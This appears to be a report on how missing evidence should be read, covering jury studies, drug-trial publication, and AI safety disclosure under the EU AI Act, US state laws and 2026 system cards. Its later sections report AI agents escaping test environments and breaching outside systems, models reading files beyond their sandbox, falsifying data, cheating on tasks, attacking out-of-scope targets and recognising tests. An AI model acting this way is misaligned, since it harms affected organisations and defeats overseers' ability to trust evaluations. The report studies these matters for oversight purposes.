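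The dispute is mostly about whether television is to blame, but Rappoport's theorem concerns whether jurors who expect more evidence are less willing to convict without it, wherever their expectations come from. Kim, Barak and Shelton (2009) examined this in the Ann Arbor data. They found that watching *CSI* had no direct effect on the verdicts people said they would reach. But viewers expected more scientific evidence, and people who expected more were less willing to convict on circumstantial evidence alone. They found no such indirect effect when the only evidence was eyewitness testimony.

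The result for circumstantial evidence fits the theorem, but it doesn't show that higher expectations caused the reluctance to convict. People who think highly of laboratories may both expect DNA evidence and distrust other kinds of proof. A juror might also blame missing DNA evidence on careless police rather than on a prosecutor who is hiding an unhelpful result. Also, the answers came from a questionnaire about imaginary cases. In a direct test, researchers would tell mock jurors different things about how often police find DNA, then show them all the same trial.

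### Food labels and company forecasts

Food labels offer evidence about buyers who spend their own money. Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States in the 1990s. Low-fat dressings already carried labels, while many fattier ones did not. When the rest had to add them, the fattiest dressings lost sales. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the labels should not have hurt those sales. The new labels may also have made shoppers pay more attention to fat, so the fall in sales isn't an exact measure of their earlier scepticism.

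Company forecasts are harder to interpret. Bertomeu and colleagues estimate that silence lowers investors' expectations by 0.11 standard deviations, but they derived this figure by assuming that investors' expectations are correct on average, not from share prices. Under that assumption, good news in published forecasts has to be balanced by bad news behind silence. Managers publish a forecast in about 35% of cases, and the average published forecast is 0.21 standard deviations above what analysts expect. For the overall average to be zero, the expectation for silent companies has to be −0.11.

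So the estimate of 0.11 shows how sceptical investors should be. To test how sceptical they are, researchers would have to compare it with how share prices respond to silence. The estimate also suggests that managers are only mildly selective. The chance that a manager published a forecast is about 34% when the company's eventual earnings match analysts' expectations, and 38% when earnings are one standard deviation higher. Silence is therefore weak evidence of bad news, and an investor who gave it little weight wouldn't be far wrong.

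### Drug trials before and after registration

Drug companies have to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of their trials when they apply to sell a drug, but for many years they could choose which trials to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

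The files covered 74 trials. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and all but one of these were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgement. To a doctor reading the journals, 94% of the published trials would have looked positive, whereas the FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did.

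Scepticism would have corrected much of this error. Of the 23 missing trials, 22 were negative or questionable. A doctor who knew about all 74 trials and assumed that every missing one had failed would have counted 48 successes, or 65%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, a kind of misreporting that verifiable disclosure games rule out. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held results back or journals had rejected them. They also didn't measure what doctors believed, so their study doesn't show how sceptical readers were.

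Most doctors could not easily find out how many trials there were. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them publicly before enrolling patients, so readers could count the trials with missing results.

Reporting has improved since then. Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that journals had accurately reported about half of the negative trials, compared with three of 36 in the earlier study. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by an American government institute. Of those published before 2000, when the main American trial register opened, 57% found a significant benefit, compared with 8% of those published later. Registration makes it harder for researchers to switch to a more favourable outcome after seeing the results, which may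 explain part of the fall. But these are before-and-after comparisons, and other things also changed, including the standard of care against which new treatments were tested.

Registration hasn't produced full disclosure either. A 2007 American law requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. If readers treated a missing result as a failure, sponsors with decent results would have a strong reason to post them. The number of missing results therefore suggests that readers seldom check the register, or that sponsors often have innocent reasons for silence. Companies have the most to gain from hiding a failed trial, yet they reported on time more often than universities and hospitals, which gives some support to the second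 explanation.

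## What the law makes AI developers disclose about safety

AI developers, like drug companies, run safety tests on their own products and learn the results first. Governments have begun to limit what developers can keep private. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. These companies have had legal duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission, which supervises them through its AI Office, has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

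A disclosure law can change four quantities in the models: the chance that evidence exists, the cost of concealing it, the cost of disclosing it, and how much the receiver can learn from a second source. This report makes the match between legal rules and these quantities; legislators did not state it as their reasoning.

### What developers must test and record

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a provider must keep a record of how it tested its model and what it found, and give the record to the AI Office on request. The European Commission explains in its guidance that providers of models that pose "systemic risks", usually because the models are very capable, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These risks include cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act,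 putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits each signatory to write a Model Report for the AI Office before putting a model on the market. The signatory must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, describe how it ran and scored the tests, and justify any lack of independent evaluators.

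These duties make developers more likely to have evidence. They also remove the excuse that protects a silent seller in the Dye model, which is that the seller may have no evidence. A developer of a systemic-risk model who claims to have no test results is admitting a breach of the law. Developers therefore risk a penalty under the Act for never testing as well as for hiding results. In the car example, a penalty of that kind led more sellers to test.

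The developer still decides which results are relevant, and the Code's list of required contents doesn't include evaluations the developer considered irrelevant. A developer could run several versions of a test, decide, perhaps correctly, that the worst results came from a badly designed version, and leave them out. The AI Office, like the buyer who sees three passes, would then not know how many tests were run.

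The Code does limit selection within each evaluation. For every relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of what the model received and what it produced. The AI Office can ask for more. If developers could choose the samples, they could nearly always find five good ones. With random samples, the chance of seeing a problem depends on how common it is:

| Share of test runs in which the model misbehaves | Chance that 5 samples include one of them | Chance with 50 samples | Chance with 300 samples |
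|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 26% |

Five samples are too few to reveal rare misbehaviour, which may matter most in a safety test. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to also disclose any individual runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, but the developer chooses those runs.

Developers must also keep the report up to date, so they can't wait for a better moment to reveal bad news. They must revise it if, for example, a serious incident undermines their case that the model is safe enough. For their most capable models, they must normally send a new version at least every six months. Each update comes with a log of what changed and why, so a developer that drops a result from an earlier version has to explain the omission or break its commitment.

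### Who sees the results

Signatories must show the AI Office the whole Model Report, redacted only where national security laws require it. Officials must treat any trade secrets in a provider's documentation as confidential. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies must also publish summarised versions, with only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

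The disclosure cost depends on the receiver. If a developer published its full results, competitors might copy its methods and attackers might learn where the model is weak. Showing the same results to the AI Office mainly takes staff time and carries some risk of a leak. A high disclosure cost is an innocent reason for silence, but that excuse is weaker when only the AI Office will see the results. The AI Office therefore has more reason to distrust a gap in what it receives than the public has to distrust a gap in the public summary.

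Signatories must pass on outside evaluators' reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer might therefore leave out an unfavourable report because of a contract it drafted itself, although its duty to include all relevant results may still cover the report's findings.

A company can also exaggerate its need for secrecy. Once formal proceedings begin, the Commission's rules for evaluations and fines, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it ask a company to justify its claim to confidentiality for each document and to describe every redaction. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This makes a false claim of high disclosure cost less useful, though it doesn't change the true cost.

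### Fines for omissions and for lies

Article 91 requires providers to supply the information the Commission requests. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for refusing to answer as for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

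A fine adds to the cost of concealment only to the extent that the company expects to be caught. If this company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, hiding a result costs it at most €60 million on average. Judging by money alone, it would reveal a result that would lose it €40 million in business and might hide one that would lose it €100 million.

Several measures make violations more likely to be discovered. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing, up to five years after it ends. An information request restarts the five years, but the total usually cannot exceed ten. The Code commits signatories not to punish staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers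 and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

Unlike the senders in disclosure games, AI developers can forge evidence, and the maximum fine under the Act is no higher for forging evidence than for refusing to answer. Within that limit, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, so it can still fine a lie more heavily. But officials always notice a refusal and may never notice a lie. Suppose a company expects the maximum fine for either breach, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that officials will detect a lie. Its expected fine is €600 million if it refuses and €120 million if it lies. Whether the evidence is hard therefore depends on how likely someone is to check it, not on the size of the fine.

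For some AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, EU law comes closer to the rules of a disclosure game, in which the sender may stay silent but may not lie. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes "simple" requests for information about systems that the AI Office alone supervises, such as products from the company that made the underlying model. The company doesn't have to reply, but if it does, it risks a fine for an incorrect or misleading answer.

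### When the Commission runs its own tests

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has received is not enough to judge whether the provider complies. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

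Testers can get more access than ordinary customers. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to request access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its source code, the computers that run it, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the testers do, which prevents the provider from watching the tests and revealing only what officials are about to discover.

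The Commission's tests correspond to a second source of evidence in the models. A developer dealing with the AI Office risks a fine if it hides evidence, and disclosure is little burden, so Kartik and colleagues' result implies that the prospect of a test should make the developer more open. However, the result requires the sources to be independent, and testers who only reran the developer's own evaluations might repeat its mistakes.

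The number of models officials can test also matters. In September 2026, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure test environments so as not to rely on providers' statements alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that two months later, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results.

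### What officials may infer from a gap

The Act's articles on information requests, evaluations and fines, along with the implementing regulation, let officials request missing information, test the model themselves and fine the provider. These rules contain no instruction to assume the worst when information is missing, an assumption lawyers call an adverse inference.

A few rules come closer to treating missing evidence as a sign of danger. A company has at least 21 days to reply to the European Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission may ignore evidence submitted after the deadline. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show in some other way that it meets its duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, so a lack of proof counts against it. But that proof concerns compliance with the law, so officials don't conclude from its absence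 that the provider's model is dangerous.

The Commission also has stronger measures than fines. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The implementing regulation lets it keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and there are initial grounds for finding a breach. A missing document might count as a breach, but the Commission would still have to show the urgent risk.

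Without an adverse inference, a company can gain by staying silent. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion has test results that would lead the Commission to withdraw its model, costing the company €2 billion. If it refuses to hand over the results, it pays a fine of at most €600 million, and it loses the model only if the Commission's own tests reveal the problem. Refusing is cheaper on average as long as the chance of the tests revealing the problem is below 70%. If the Commission instead treated every refusal as proof of danger and withdrew the model, the company would gain nothing by refusing.

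A strict rule of that kind would also hurt developers whose evidence is missing for innocent reasons. Officials can apply the same suspicion more cautiously by using it to decide which models to test. Rappoport's theorem suggests which developers to examine first, if its assumptions hold reasonably well. A signatory to the Code has promised random samples from every relevant evaluation, so if samples are missing, it probably chose not to send them. The Code lets small companies give less detail, so officials have less reason to expect the same samples from them.

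### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq dates them to the 29th. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to answer them.

One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Anyone can see when such a summary is missing. Earlier that month, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group in Ireland, had counted the published summaries and estimated that 20 models lacked one. Every provider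 knows what it trained its model on, so it can't credibly claim to have nothing to disclose. Even so, the Commission responded by asking for the missing information.

Gaps in what companies report about incidents are harder to see. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Both companies reported incidents to the AI Office, but the Commission sent them further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

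The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. According to Uuk, it also wanted to know how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. If the companies answer fully and truthfully, the count of incidents will partly serve the purpose of a test register, because officials can compare it with the number of reports they received.

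However, the count may be wrong for an innocent reason. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A company that reports nothing may then have no evidence to disclose, as in the Dye model. If models become harder to monitor, developers will have less evidence about incidents, and officials will have less reason to treat a missing report as a sign that a company is hiding an incident, though they may still have good reason to worry about the model.

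The dispute over what the Act covers also affects how much officials can learn. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* report that some lawyers argue the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told journalists that the rules don't apply during testing unless a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. On either view, a developer may not have to disclose a failure that stayed inside its laboratory, at least until it releases the model. If it cancels the model because of that failure, it may never have to write a Model Report. The AI Office would then mostly see test results for models that developers thought good enough to sell.

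In October, some news outlets described the requests as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Virkkunen still called investigations a possible next step and said the AI Office was analysing the companies' first answers.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. It applies most fully to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

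| Question | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53, as signed | Quantity in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence must exist? | Test records; a full Model Report from signatories | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Chance that evidence exists |
| Who sees it? | The AI Office sees everything except national security redactions; the public sees summaries | The public, with redactions; a state office also receives summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | Disclosure cost |
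| What is the highest penalty for omission? | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Concealment cost |
| What is the highest penalty for falsehood? | The same | The same | Cost of forgery, which the models treat as infinite |
| Can anyone test independently? | The Commission and its experts | The state has no power to test; companies must state how far outside evaluators took part | Second source of evidence |

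A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies with the most extensive duties under SB 53. What a company loses by concealing information therefore depends more on how many violations a court finds and on the damage to its reputation. SB 53 doesn't penalise false or misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also doesn't tell officials to assume the worst when an assessment is missing.

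The law lets companies remove material from the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Unravelling requires readers to know that the evidence exists, and a marked redaction shows them that it does. But the stated reason may be genuine, since a company with reassuring results might still remove instructions for making a weapon. Readers therefore shouldn't treat every redaction as a bad result.

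New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. She said that developers who fail to report or make false statements would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher penalty for later violations raises the cost of concealment for a company that expects to break the rules repeatedly.

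Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who can see a company's internal records may find omissions that readers of its published reports could not detect, but how much the audits reveal will depend on the auditors' access and on who pays them.

The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. A company that breaks it may lose the public's trust but faces no fine under it, so the accord further discourages concealment only if people find out about a breach and care.

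## What AI developers' evaluation reports show and leave out

Most of what the public knows about a new AI model's safety comes from its system card, a report the developer publishes at release on how it tested the model and what it found. In September 2026, two leading developers published system cards within two days of each other.

### Two system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability.

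| | Anthropic, 1 September | OpenAI, 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of tests | Designing RNA sequences; exploiting known flaws in a browser engine | Respecting a blocked command; simulated coding work inside OpenAI |
| Examples of sample sizes | 8 attempts at the RNA task; 5 trials for each of 41 browser flaws | 54,218 simulated coding tasks |
| Outside testers include | METR, an American non-profit | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research and Gray Swan |
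| Examples of what is withheld, and why | Many measures of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, as sensitive | Some results based on very few cases, as unreliable |

Both companies published results that reflect badly on them. OpenAI found that monitors reading the model's written reasoning were less likely to spot misbehaviour than with its predecessor. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that an external tester had seen the new model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment.

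These admissions don't prove that the reports are complete. In Dziuda's model, biased experts admit some faults because a one-sided report would look dishonest. Developers also risk legal penalties if they conceal results.

### How counting changes a result

Anthropic ran its model on the RNA task eight times. One attempt at predicting how well the sequences would work beat the best of 57 human participants. But Anthropic's threshold for concern uses the model's average score, which was above the 90th percentile of human scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight attempts is typically 1.4 standard deviations above the average, so a reader who sees only the best score needs to know how many attempts there were.

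The number of runs matters even more for rare misbehaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. The previous model had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

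How testers score cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester ignores those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

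A developer could therefore mislead people with a figure that is accurate under its scoring rule. It could quote 270 hours to impress customers or 11.3 hours to reassure a regulator. If a report gives a single figure without the scoring rule, readers have reason to suspect that the developer chose the rule that suited it.

### What outsiders can check

Readers of a system card often can't check what it shows, although disclosure games assume that the receiver can. Anthropic ran most of its tests itself. In one of them, CoBench, a model is given old copies of the company's code and internal messages and must find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers once solved. OpenAI based its 54,218 simulated tasks on its employees' coding sessions. Nobody outside either company can repeat its test without its private data.

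Outside testers with special access can't always check the final product either. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the safeguards in the version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI launched. OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked, and readers had to rely on that statement.

Figures can also be wrong by accident. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. It recorded the correction in a public change log, so readers can at least see that the figures changed.

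Anthropic's card includes an outside review by METR. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could also test the model for ten business days and read its reasoning. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wasn't trying to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's risk thresholds. METR also relied on one source that it couldn't disclose, so readers can't fully check its conclusion.

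An outside tester can find problems that the developer's own tests miss. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby, which the model never attacked. OpenAI warned that this didn't prove the model would respect every limit. AISI simulated similar tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500 runs.

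AISI wasn't sure what these attacks meant, because the model often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but in 51% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

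*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) explains how much it can matter whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model misbehaves in 1% of tests. If the model passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But that calculation assumes that the model can't adapt its behaviour to being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this when their software detected an emissions test. If a misaligned model had a 50% chance of recognising every test and behaving well throughout, a model that passed all 1,000 would still have a one in three chance of being misaligned.

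A developer might therefore publish every result it has and still leave readers knowing little about how its AI model will behave in use. In Rappoport's model, good results from evaluations that AI models can recognise as tests are less valuable to the receiver.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator who could see all of a developer's test records could show how many tests exist, as the test register described earlier would. Readers would benefit only if the evaluator could publish that number without the developer's approval, because otherwise they would still have to trust the company.

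### What a missing test may mean

Readers don't know how many tests a developer ran. METR's statement gives them a clue. Anthropic chose to share scores from 212 benchmarks with METR, while the capabilities chapter of Anthropic's card has headings for only about three dozen. Even allowing for the tests in other chapters, METR probably saw many scores that the public didn't. But that number doesn't show how often Anthropic ran each benchmark or which others it left out.

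A missing test is easier to interpret if the developer included it in earlier reports. OpenAI dropped two tests of whether hidden instructions in web pages or other material could hijack a model, saying that recent models had nearly perfect scores. Readers can use the old scores to judge whether that explanation is plausible. Anthropic skipped several automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. The missing results are not a sign of weakness, since Anthropic has in effect admitted that the model would probably do very well.

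A stated rule for leaving results out also helps readers. In one chart of the RNA results, Anthropic left out every attempt that scored below the median human. Readers know there were eight attempts, so they can count the points on the chart and work out how many fell below that level. In some of its monitoring tests, OpenAI doesn't report results based on fewer than three cases of the target behaviour. Readers can infer from a gap that the behaviour was rare in that test, or that the monitor had little to find.

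Rappoport's theorem implies that an unexplained gap in a report is more suspicious the more likely the developer is to have run the missing test. Omitting a standard test whose results every competitor publishes is therefore more suspicious than omitting an expensive new one.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose, using 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their models. In its December 2025 edition, the average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the questions and the companies had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A low score shows that information isn't public, but not whether the company has it, which a receiver in the Dye model needs to judge.

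STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, is narrower. It sets out what a developer should report about tests of chemical and biological risks, so that readers can judge how rigorous the tests were. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more. Its expert panel grades companies' safety practices as well as what they publish, so a poor grade might reflect risky practices that a company disclosed fully. The highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

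### Looking safe and looking capable

In Rappoport's model, the sender always wants a higher action, and the receiver knows it. This assumption fits tests of misbehaviour fairly well, since customers and regulators both prefer models that don't deceive people or break out of test environments. It fits tests of ability less well, because the same high score can attract customers and worry regulators. For example, OpenAI promoted Astra on its launch page as "the best model for software engineering to date", and skill at software engineering also helps with hacking.

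Suppose every developer has a score for its model's hacking ability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and can publish it or hide it. Half want to look as capable as possible, perhaps because they sell to security firms, and the other half want to look as harmless as possible. Readers can't tell which kind a developer is.

Developers of the first kind hide scores that are lower than readers would assume after silence, and developers of the second kind hide scores that are higher. Together, the hidden scores cover the whole range evenly and average 0.5. So although half of all developers are hiding a score, readers expect a silent developer's ability to be 0.5 on average, just as they would if nobody had reported anything.

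Expecting more evidence makes no difference here either. If only some developers had a score, readers would still expect 0.5 when a developer reported none. Rappoport's theorem doesn't apply, because the two kinds of developer want to move readers' beliefs in opposite directions. Readers can't learn anything from a missing ability test until they work out whom the developer was trying to impress.

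A report's audience can help readers interpret a missing score. A hacking score left out of a sales brochure is probably low, while one left out of a safety filing may well be high. A system card addresses both audiences, so an omission there is harder to interpret.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

Publishing some kinds of evidence could help an attacker, and this risk tends to be greater for more dangerous models. In the earlier car example, by contrast, showing a report cost 0.2 whatever the score.

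Suppose half of all models are dangerous. Developers of dangerous models never publish detailed results of weapons tests, because criminals could use the details. Developers of harmless models leave them out one time in five, for other reasons. A reader who finds the details missing should then raise the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 83%, even though the developer may have behaved responsibly by withholding them.

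Danger is a better excuse for withholding a test's details than for withholding its score, because a developer can publish the score without the details. Anthropic tested whether its model could design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It reported that the model met all five criteria for one of ten viruses, but did not publish the designs. It also doubted that the test was a good guide to what would work in a laboratory, and plans to stop using it.

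Anthropic's measures of how much AI speeds up its own research are a less clear case. Anthropic removed many of them from the public version of its August risk report because they were sensitive. One of its risk thresholds depends on whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, and Anthropic says the measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Competitors might learn from the missing figures even if they were reassuring, so leaving them out is weak evidence of danger. But readers can't check one of the main grounds for Anthropic's conclusion.

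### Three incident disclosures

Developers choose when to publish a system card, but an incident can happen at any time, and outsiders may not know there is anything to report. In 2026, the public and governments learned about incidents in different ways.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, gave the company's assessment of the alignment risk from the earlier Fable 5 as "very low". On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. In August it raised its assessment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

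The gap between April and July doesn't show how long Anthropic knew about the incidents without disclosing them. If it learned of the breaches only in late July, it had no evidence to disclose earlier, like a seller without a report in the Dye model. If it knew sooner, readers of the July card lacked evidence that later changed the company's own assessment.

Google confirmed an incident in September, after a press report. By then the public knew there was something to ask about, so silence would have looked worse than it had before the report. The confirmation is therefore weaker evidence of Google's willingness to volunteer bad news than an earlier announcement would have been.

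OpenAI notified the Australian government of an incident, so that government knew evidence existed and could ask for more. Other readers learn nothing from a private notice unless somebody makes it public. People who follow only company announcements therefore can't conclude that a month without announcements had no incidents.

### A simulation of the evaluation market

Secret tests might make it harder for developers to produce flattering scores. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated this with six developers competing over 40 rounds, along with customers, investors, journalists and a regulator. Language models made the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules did in others.

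Each simulated model has abilities in six areas, such as reasoning, coding and safety, and each benchmark gives some areas more weight than others. Developers invest in whatever seems to raise their scores. The published score is a developer's best so far, so it never falls. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between this score and customers' satisfaction with the model, giving more weight to customers whose needs matched the benchmark.

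They then replaced public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers couldn't see. In the runs with language models, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks but grew on the other three.

The gap can grow because the secret questions may test a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning. On a public medical benchmark that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, it scores about 0.61. If the secret version weights them equally, the score rises to 0.65, although the model is no better for doctors who mainly need medical knowledge. In the simulation, developers had concentrated on reasoning because the benchmarks as a group rewarded it.

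Dave and colleagues present these results as hypotheses to test, not as forecasts for real companies. They chose the weights of each benchmark, and customer satisfaction depends on their assumptions about what people need. If they counted only customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks would switch between shrinking and growing gaps. The simulation also leaves out developers' internal safety tests, which make up much of a system card. Dave and colleagues describe how they could add compulsory disclosure and audits, but they haven't yet simulated either, so their results don't show whether these measures would make developers' reports more complete.
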